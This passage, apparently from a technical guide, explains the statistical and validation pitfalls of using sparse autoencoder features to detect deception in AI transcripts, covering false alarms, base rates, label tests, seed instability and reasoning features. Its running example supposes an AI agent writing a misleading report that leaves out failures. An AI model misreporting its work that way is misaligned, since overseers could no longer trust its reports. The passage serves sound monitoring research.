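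The maximum detects a short burst in a transcript of any length. But it depends on a single token, so one extreme value decides the result, as in the recipe. Such values are common at the start of a text. Ronge and colleagues found Llama features that activate far more strongly on the marker opening every text than on ordinary words. One labelled as monetary values reached 156 on the marker, and one labelled as weight loss reached about 100. Ranking transcripts by the maximum of such a feature would compare only its activations on the marker. The obvious fix is to exclude such markers before summarising, as McDougall and colleagues did when they measured how often their features were active.

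The best summary also depends on where the model puts the information. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, taking the maximum over the prompt did not help much compared with reading one fixed position. They suspect that the model had already gathered the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn. When Anthropic researchers studied biology-related misuse, taking the maximum gave a slight advantage, perhaps because the evidence was spread through the prompt. A lie in the middle of an agent's log seems closer to the second case, since nobody knows beforehand which token to read.

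### Longer transcripts, more false alarms

The pump report and the long agent log have the same maximum of 8, but the agent log had twenty times as many chances to reach it by accident. Suppose background activation passes the cut on one token in 10,000, independently of every other token. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which comes to about 10% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 10,000 and 99% for 50,000. A feature that looks very quiet token by token will therefore raise an alarm in almost every long transcript. To keep the chance at 1% for 50,000 tokens, background could pass the cut on only one token in five million. Watching 50 such features over 1,000 tokens is as bad as watching one over 50,000, if the features are independent.

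The same effect raises the maximum activation even without a threshold. In the interference example, where the background has a typical size of 1, the highest value is usually around 3.2 in 1,000 tokens and around 4.2 in 50,000. Ranking transcripts by maximum activation will therefore favour long ones.

Tokens are not really independent, and a topic or a mixed feature tends to cause alarms in clusters. Suppose that background still passes the cut on one token in 10,000 overall, but always in runs of 20 tokens. A run then starts only once in every 200,000 tokens, and the chances are lower:

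| Transcript length | Independent tokens | Runs of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 22% |

Fewer transcripts produce false alarms, but each false alarm is more convincing. Twenty high activations in a row look like strong evidence, but a single passage about espionage could have caused them all.

Alarms also cluster in certain kinds of text. Suppose the background rate is one in 1,000 tokens for a tenth of all transcripts, such as those about security or crime fiction, and zero for the rest. The average is still one in 10,000, but nearly every 10,000-token transcript in that tenth will contain an alarm, and no other transcript will.

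Dependence can also increase the share of transcripts that contain an alarm. If every transcript is 10,000 tokens long, a feature that exceeds the threshold only on the opening marker does so on one token in 10,000 but raises an alarm in every transcript.

The average rate per token is therefore a poor basis for choosing a threshold, and it is better to calibrate on whole transcripts. The investigator collects transcripts that don't contain the behaviour but match the ones under study in length, format, subject and type of task, calculates the same summary statistic for each, and sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them exceed it. This accounts for clusters, topics and length without modelling them explicitly.

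How closely the sample matches the transcripts being studied matters more than how large it is. Web text is unsuitable for setting a threshold for agent logs, and honest pump reports won't show how strongly the feature activates on spy novels. Mei and Ma's experiments showed that adding a system prompt can shift activations, so a threshold may need rechecking when the format changes. Small samples still limit precision. With 1,000 matched transcripts, a threshold that ten of them exceed could have a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. If some of the matched transcripts contain unnoticed instances of the behaviour, the threshold will be too high.

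A percentile doesn't measure how much misbehaviour there is. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude's training, for example, uses the 99th percentile, and about 1% of any collection of transcripts lies above its own 99th percentile even if every transcript is harmless.

### When the behaviour is rare

Even a well-calibrated cut produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Take an invented collection of 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain deliberate deception. The feature flags 60% of those and 1% of the rest:

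| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No deception | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

Only 60 of the 1,059 flags are right, or about 6%. The feature also misses 40 of the 100 real cases.

This doesn't make the flag worthless. The likelihood ratio shows how much it is worth: the chance of a flag when there is deception, divided by the chance of a flag when there isn't. Here it is 60% / 1% = 60. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it:

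(1 : 999) × 60 = 60 : 999, or about 1 to 17

The flag raised the chance of deception from 0.1% to about 6%. That makes it very useful for choosing which 1,059 of 100,000 transcripts to read, but a poor basis for claiming that a particular model lied.

The same flag can be strong evidence when an investigator already has reason for suspicion. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the pump report is deliberately misleading, because the log shows failures that the report leaves out. The odds are 1 to 4 before the flag and 15 to 1 after it, which is a probability of about 94%. This assumes that the likelihood ratio of 60 also applies to pump reports, which it may not if the calibration text is a poor match for the case.

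A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. If another such test has a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability rises from 6% to about 55%. A "secrecy" feature from the same dictionary wouldn't count as independent if it is active on the same tokens for the same reason.

Specificity grades also depend on how common the concept is in the text, because specificity here means the share of active tokens where the concept is present. When a feature with a likelihood ratio of 60 activates, the concept is present 55% of the time if one passage in 50 contains it, and 6% of the time if one in 1,000 does. A feature that Templeton and colleagues' method graded as highly specific on general text could therefore do much worse on agent logs where the concept hardly ever occurs, even if the encoder behaved identically.

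A stricter activation threshold usually makes each flag more reliable but misses more deceptive transcripts. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the threshold flags 30% of those and 0.1% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 300. About 23% of the flags are then correct, but 70 deceptive transcripts are missed.

### Telling signal from background

The size of an activation alone doesn't separate signal from background, because features have very different ranges. A value of 8 might be the highest that one feature reaches in a million tokens, but ordinary for another that is active on almost everything. The useful comparison is between a feature's activation on text with the behaviour and its activation on similar text without it.

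For the invented pump report, that would mean collecting honest reports of about the same length, written from similar logs in response to similar requests. Suppose the deception feature has an activation of 8 or more in 12 of 20 reports known to be dishonest. If it also does in 2 of 200 honest reports, the likelihood ratio is about 60. If it does in 80 of the 200, the ratio is 1.5, even though the pump report and its activation of 8 are the same. In that case, the activation is mostly a reaction to sales language or to test reports in general.

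The location of the activation also matters. If a burst on the false sentence disappears when the log is edited to make the sentence true, it is much better evidence than an equally strong burst on the product name. But the investigator has to choose the sentence before looking at the activations, because a long transcript will have a suspicious-looking peak somewhere.

Weak activations can pass the same test. If the feature stays below 0.5 in honest reports and sits at 2 throughout the dishonest ones, an activation of 2 is a signal, and a threshold of 4 would have hidden it. Even a dense feature can be informative when it departs from its usual level, as does the pair of features that tracks the model's uncertainty. The investigator has to measure how far such a feature moved, because knowing that it was active is no use.

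## Testing whether a feature means what its label says

A dictionary can have millions of features, so language models write nearly all the labels, often from the passages that activated each feature most strongly. Another language model, the scorer, then tests the label by using it to predict where the feature was active in passages shown without their activations.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

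Researchers score these predictions in three main ways. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for single neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts the strength of each activation, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that take less and use yes-or-no answers.

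In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activated the feature. In fuzzing, the passages have some words marked, and the scorer decides whether those words fit the label. One example in the fuzzing prompt is a feature labelled as American football positions, specifically the tight end. One passage has "tight end" marked, just before a player's name, and fits the label. Another has "about" and "men" marked in a sentence about football coaches. A scorer that looked only at the topic might accept the second passage, so *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes fuzzing as the stricter test.

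Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because some papers report accuracy and others report AUC. AUC is the chance that the scorer ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

The choice of inactive passages can matter a great deal. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" really responds only to forged documents, and the scorer uses the label to predict these activations:

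| Passage | Actual activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| A forged passport | 8 | 9 |
| A spy's false papers | 6 | 7 |
| A cake recipe | 0 | 0 |
| A weather forecast | 0 | 0 |
| A bus timetable | 0 | 0 |

With the bus timetable, the correlation between the scorer's predictions and the actual activations is almost exactly 1. If a politician's lie replaces the timetable, the actual activation is still 0 but the scorer predicts 8, and the correlation drops to 0.68. Most tests use random text, which contains few such near misses. *Semantic Regexes*, for instance, tested each label on 50 active passages and 50 random ones. A label that is much too broad can therefore get an excellent score.

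### Why the top examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documented an early version of this problem in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The researchers chose a neuron in the final layer, ran a large dataset of sentences through the model and read the ones that activated the neuron most. Those sentences seemed to share a simple meaning, but the top sentences from a different dataset seemed to share a different one.

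The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of English sentences. Linear combinations of neurons produced the same illusion. This is relevant to SAEs because the encoder also computes a weighted combination of the model's activations, although training optimizes those weights. The paper recommends using several datasets.

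Suppose a labelling model is given only passages from novels, and a feature's strongest activations all occur where spies lie to their handlers. "Deception" would be a reasonable label. In engineering documents, the same feature might activate most strongly on instructions about confidential files, and the model would label it "confidentiality". Neither set of examples would show that the feature also responds to the other kind of text.

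Many pipelines now sample from the full range of activation strengths, since labels tend to fit weak activations less well. *Semantic Regexes* drew its active passages from ten bands of activation strength. Sampling this way helps with weak activations, but it can't show what the feature does on kinds of text missing from the sample.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Even a varied set of active examples leaves out the cases where the feature should have been active and wasn't. Here are 1,000 invented passages, of which 100 involve deception:

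| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception present | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Deception absent | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 passages on which the feature is active, 45 contain deception, so its precision is 90%. Interpretability researchers often call this specificity, a term statisticians use for the share of deception-free passages on which the feature is inactive. The feature's sensitivity is 45%, because it is active on 45 of the 100 deceptive passages. Someone who browses only active examples won't see the 55 it misses and will think the feature is very good.

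A detection test would not reveal the problem either. Suppose it uses all 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, and the scorer recognises deception perfectly. The scorer is right about the 45 active passages that contain deception and the roughly 47 inactive ones that don't. The label's accuracy is therefore about 92%, even though the feature misses more than half of the deception.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity directly. For each feature, they:

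1. collected 15 short passages that activated it, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activations;
2. gave the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked for ten new texts with the same properties;
3. ran the new texts through the model under study and counted how many activated the feature.

The label was deliberately left out of the prompt. In early trials, adding an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

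The main test used a public dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Overall, label score and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24.

The new texts might have been bad examples, so the researchers had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. These raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

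Features were less sensitive in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and the decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often features were active. Sensitivity was slightly higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. In a further test, sensitivity fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs, even Matryoshka SAEs.

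These averages are probably too favourable for a feature like "deception". The study excluded rare features and features that were often inactive when the passage was cut to ten tokens on either side of the activating token. The second rule would exclude a feature that activates on a false sentence only when given a page of context. Together, the rules excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries but only 51% in the smaller ones, so the averages are also less comparable across dictionary sizes than they appear.

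The test also measures sensitivity to texts like the feature's own examples, not to the concept in its label. The feature for forged documents could get a perfect score because GPT-4.1-mini would write ten more passages about forgery. To learn whether the feature detects deception, someone would have to write examples of deception without first seeing the feature's examples.

### Another run, another dictionary

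A label can be accurate for a feature that another training run would never have produced. SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. To compare two SAEs, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average overlap between directions. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with an overlap of at least 0.7 each time.

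Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 features each and shared only 30%. In a typical one of nine SAEs trained for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features shared by more dictionaries had better label scores on average, but some unshared features also scored well. For example, a feature in one dictionary for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 for detection. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words.

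Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a close match for its decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% do. The proportions depended strongly on the SAE's design:

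| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Removing a random set of stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. This is mildly reassuring for abstract labels such as "deception", though a tendency across thousands of features is weak evidence about any one of them.

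Unstable features are more than noise, because as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no features in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data, where features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others reappeared almost always.

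They also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. Training a single SAE for longer helped less, and its share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

A feature that is stable across training runs can still fail to match its label. Training rewards absorption, so a "starts with S" feature that misses "short" could well have the same gap in every run. ReLU SAEs are the most stable in the table, but Tian and colleagues found that their features had consistently low sensitivity.

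### No canonical list

There is evidence against many researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Dictionaries trained with different seeds differ, which counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues also moved features between dictionaries and decomposed feature directions, and the results count against completeness and atomicity.

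The smallest in a set of GPT-2 dictionaries has 768 features and none for the phrase "make sure", which the next larger dictionary has. Researchers also broke down each feature's direction in a dictionary of 49,152 features into about four parts. A feature for rugby contains parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R, and one for the Android operating system contains a part for Californian cities. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The breakdown is approximate, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

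Phrases such as "the model's deception feature" imply that the model has one fixed feature for deception, which these results contradict. One dictionary may have a single deception feature, a larger one may have a dozen, and one trained with a different random seed may divide the concept differently. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

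Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model really uses. On this view, a feature can be a good detector without being unique, just as a linear probe need not be the only possible probe for its concept. Suppose two SAEs each have a feature that is active on 18 of 20 dishonest test reports and 1 of 200 honest ones, but the two directions overlap by only 0.6. Paulo and Belrose's rule would not count the features as shared, but either one would help an investigator find dishonest reports.

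This reply is right about detection, but it doesn't justify conclusions that depend on the dictionary being a complete or unique inventory, because the dictionary's contents depend partly on the SAE. Examples of such conclusions are "the model has no concept of sabotage, because no feature has that label" and "the model distinguishes eleven kinds of deception".

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

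In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, so the models retained nothing from training. They then trained SAEs on these models' activation vectors, had a Llama model label 100 features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

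In many cases, the scores were about as good as for the trained models. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in larger ones. In a control test, the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random starting vector, so repeats of the same word no longer shared one. The scores then fell to nearly chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can learn a feature for "secret" even from a random network, because the network gives the same word similar vectors each time. "The word secret" is then an accurate label, but it is evidence only that the text contains a cue, not that the model has learned to represent secrecy.

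Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on trained models differ from SAEs on random models in a way that an average label score doesn't capture. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

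The share of features that are stable across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, this share fell sharply, but detection scores could still be high.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE rather than the language model. First, they tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic vectors made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features common and many rare, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they differed in how many of the known features they recovered. TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

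The ranking of SAE designs is less certain than the gap between reconstruction and recovery. When the researchers ran their SAEs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, TopK again did best and Matryoshka worst. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best features on the same benchmark, so training settings may matter as much as design.

The second test used real activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that had random parts:

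- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that features write are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** these directions can change, but must keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that features detect are random, and training adjusts only their thresholds and the decoder.

For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

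| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of the best single feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The third column shows how well a classifier can identify a concept, such as a person's profession, from one feature. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city without disturbing others. Label accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

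The paper's summary claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction every time, at single-feature classification in 21 and at editing in 20. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Its encoder is free to learn anything, and a direction that overlaps by 0.8 with its starting point can still overlap by 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. However, under a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for an overlap of only 0.31, the classification score fell just from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

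The frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison for reading activations, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. Training made a clear difference here, with label scores averaging 0.90 for trained features, while only about 30% of features with random encoders scored above 0.7. Out of tens of thousands of features, that 30% is still thousands with plausible labels but random encoders.

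Large dictionaries also make chance matches likely. Suppose each of the 73,728 features in the Gemma dictionaries were active on a random half of all reports. The chance that a given feature is active on eight particular dishonest reports and inactive on eight honest ones would be 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. An investigator who searched the whole dictionary would expect to find about one such feature by chance. Real features are active much less often, but the remedy is still to test the chosen feature on reports that weren't used to choose it.

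Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three random versions and report the gap between the new design and each of them on every measure.

### What SAEBench measures

Researchers long compared SAEs mainly by how well they reconstruct vectors at a given L0. *SAEBench* tests for other qualities too. Its creators trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures:

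| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces its vector |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a scorer can predict activations from the label |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features identify a known concept |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature is inactive where a more specific one takes over |
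| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject only |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few features corrects a biased classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact |

The first measure uses the model's prediction error, or loss. Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector, and 11.0 when zeros replace it. The SAE then recovers (11.0 − 3.4) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 95%, of the loss added by using zeros.

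Spurious correlation removal comes closest to testing whether a small group of features covers a whole concept. Researchers train a classifier to predict a person's profession from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so that it learns to rely on both. They then set a few gender features to zero. If those features contain everything the SAE represents about gender, the classifier has to rely on profession and becomes more accurate. If other features also carry information about gender, some of the bias remains.

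SAEs that reconstructed vectors better did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed vectors slightly worse than other designs but scored best on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0. *SAEBench* describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1 stores every vector as its own feature. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the list of active features would explain nothing. Absorption is a more realistic case that can also leave the reconstruction exact.

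Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so a top score means only that an SAE does well compared with other SAEs. The scores also describe whole dictionaries, so a dictionary with excellent averages can still contain a badly labelled deception feature.

### Checks before quoting a label

Anyone who wants to write that "the deception feature was active" in the pump report should therefore test that particular feature. A reasonable minimum is:

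1. **Read examples at every strength, from more than one kind of text.** At least one sample should consist of test reports or similar documents. If the examples suggest "confidentiality" there and "deception" in fiction, neither label is safe to quote alone.
2. **Score the label against near misses.** The inactive passages should include honest sales language, reports of failed tests and discussions of fraud, as well as random text.
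3. **Measure sensitivity on independent examples.** Someone who hasn't seen the feature's top passages should write or collect dishonest reports. If the feature is active on only 9 of 20, its silence elsewhere means little.
4. **Keep the final test separate.** None of the passages used to find the feature or write its label should count towards its score.
5. **Look for the same behaviour in another dictionary.** An SAE with a different seed or size needn't contain the same direction, but it should have a feature, or a small group of them, that is active on the same reports. If it has none, the result may depend on one training run.
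6. **Compare the feature with something simpler.** A list of suspicious words and the best feature from an SAE with a random encoder are both cheap baselines. If either separates the reports equally well, the feature adds no evidence that the model represents deception.

The investigator should then report the label with its test results, for example "a feature labelled 'deception', active on 17 of 20 dishonest test reports and 3 of 200 honest ones". If a narrower description, such as "forged documents", fits the examples, the investigator should use that instead, even if it makes the finding less interesting.

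## Do features selected for reasoning track reasoning?

A feature label such as "backtracking" or "uncertainty" describes something a model does, whereas "forged documents" only describes what a text is about. Labels for what a model does are hard to test because models that reason in writing tend to write "wait" when they go back on a step and "maybe" when they are unsure. In most transcripts, a feature for the word "wait" would activate in much the same places as a feature for the change of mind.

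### Starting from a list of words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make the best-known case that such features exist. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on written reasoning. Their SAE has 65,536 features and uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. They trained it on layer 19 activations from an equal mix of ordinary chats and reasoning traces.

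They first compared the reasoning that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a set of problems with reference solutions to the same problems, and listed the words that were much more frequent in the reasoning. After removing words that are common in books, they picked ten that express hesitation, reflection or a search for alternatives. They then ranked every feature by what they call ReasonScore:

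ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' average activations. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H is the normalised entropy over the ten words, which is 1 if the feature is equally active around all of them and 0 if it is active around only one.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4% of all activation near the ten words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active around all ten, its score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it is equally active around only two of them, H is 0.30 and the score drops to about 0.07. If "wait" is the only one of the ten it responds to, the score is −0.1. ReasonScore therefore filters out features that detect a single word, but not a feature that responds to this style of writing as a whole.

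Galichin and colleagues read passages where each of the 200 highest-scoring features was active, and judged that 46 of the features matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. As a second check, they steered each feature up and down and asked GPT-4o to describe how the output changed. Only five of the 46 fell into a mixed category for other behaviour.

### What steering did to the answers

They also tested whether the 46 features affect how well the model reasons. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest observed activation and ran the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point for nine features, changed little or fell by up to two points for 29, and fell by up to four points for the other eight. They then ran ten features on three benchmarks, taking the majority answer out of four attempts. These are some of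 the results:

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens of reasoning on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

In their abstract, Galichin and colleagues report a gain of 2.2% on benchmarks and reasoning traces that are 20.5% longer, but the two figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 with traces only 5% longer, and feature 16778 produced the 20.5% longer traces with a gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain, on the American mathematics competition AIME, came from a feature that made the traces slightly shorter. Longer traces therefore don't fully explain how these features affect accuracy.

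The gains are also small in absolute terms. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 problems out of 500, and part of it may be luck, because the researchers had picked nine of the ten features for doing well on that benchmark. The 13.4-point gain on AIME is four problems out of 30. Six of the features beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks, which is more encouraging because two of those benchmarks were not used to select the features.

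Even if the gains are real, they show only that the features can influence reasoning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats steering a strategy and identifying its computation as separate achievements. Ma and colleagues describe how steering can work without identifying the computation. Suppose a feature only detects the word "wait", and adding its direction makes the model more likely to write "wait". If the model has learned to check its work after that word, it will check more often and get more answers right. The feature then affects reasoning, but the computation that leads to the check happens elsewhere in the model.

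### Whether reasoning training created the features

Galichin and colleagues also asked when the 46 features appear. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary text, then continued its training with reasoning traces, the reasoning model, or both. They counted a feature as present if its direction overlapped by at least 0.7 with that of some feature in the new dictionary.

| Model | Text for the SAE | Share of the 46 present |
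|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

They conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training. The difference between the last two rows supports this conclusion, because the text is the same and only the model changes. But in the second row, an SAE trained on ordinary text found none of the features in the reasoning model, where they are supposed to exist. A feature's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding direction.

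Some evidence suggests that the base model already has at least one such direction. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the residual stream of base Llama 3.1 8B that causes backtracking when added to the reasoning model, but not when added to the base model. They interpret this to mean that reasoning training gave an existing direction a new use. They also report that properties of individual tokens don't trivially explain the effect, which is some reason to think the direction does more than detect words like "wait".

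### Three requirements for a reasoning feature

Instead of a word list, most researchers start from two collections of text, one with reasoning and one without, and keep the features that differ most between them. This is contrastive selection, which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists as one of the two main ways to find features for steering, alongside automatic labels. Ma and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what it finds. They accept a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three requirements:

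1. **Specificity.** It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
2. **No spurious correlation.** It doesn't activate on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. **Semantic invariance.** It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the logic.

They tested models from the Gemma and Llama families, including the reasoning model and the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. The reasoning texts came from s1K (hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning) and General Inquiry (reasoned answers to questions in many fields). The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, academic papers, code, legal texts and other sources. They took 1,000 excerpts of at most 64 tokens from each collection and recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt.

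They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. If a feature's highest activation averages 3 on reasoning and 1 on the other texts, and the standard deviation is 2.5, then d is 0.8. They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and collection. The average d of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments. A d of 0.8 is a modest separation. If the activations follow two bell curves of equal width, a random reasoning excerpt scores higher than a random Pile excerpt 71% of the time.

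A feature for reasoning in general should rank in the top 100 with either collection of reasoning texts. Ma and colleagues compared the two lists in six Gemma 3 configurations and found only 11 to 32 features in common, which casts doubt on the selection even before further tests. Many of the features that appeared in only one list probably reflect mathematics or the way one dataset phrases its answers.

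### Inserting the trigger words

To test the second requirement, the researchers found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active and inserted a few of them into excerpts from the Pile. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, or inserting short sequences that had occurred together. For each feature, they compared 500 excerpts with insertions to 500 without and kept the method with the largest effect, which was usually putting the tokens at the start.

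| Category | Cohen's d after insertion | Share of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10% to 55% |

The abstract's range of 45% to 90% across 22 configurations combines the first three categories. The "weakly token-driven" category includes small effects. At a d of 0.2, an excerpt with the inserted tokens activates a feature more strongly than one without them about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The range of 23% to 66% for strong effects is a better guide to how many candidates a few words can activate.

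Both ranges describe the 14 configurations in the main experiments, and the appendices of Ma and colleagues include results outside them. In two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates were strongly token-driven, and the total for all three categories was as low as 43%. Ranking features by other measures in one Gemma 3 model brought the total up to 96%. How much these features depend on single words varies a lot between models, or between the SAEs that Google trained for them.

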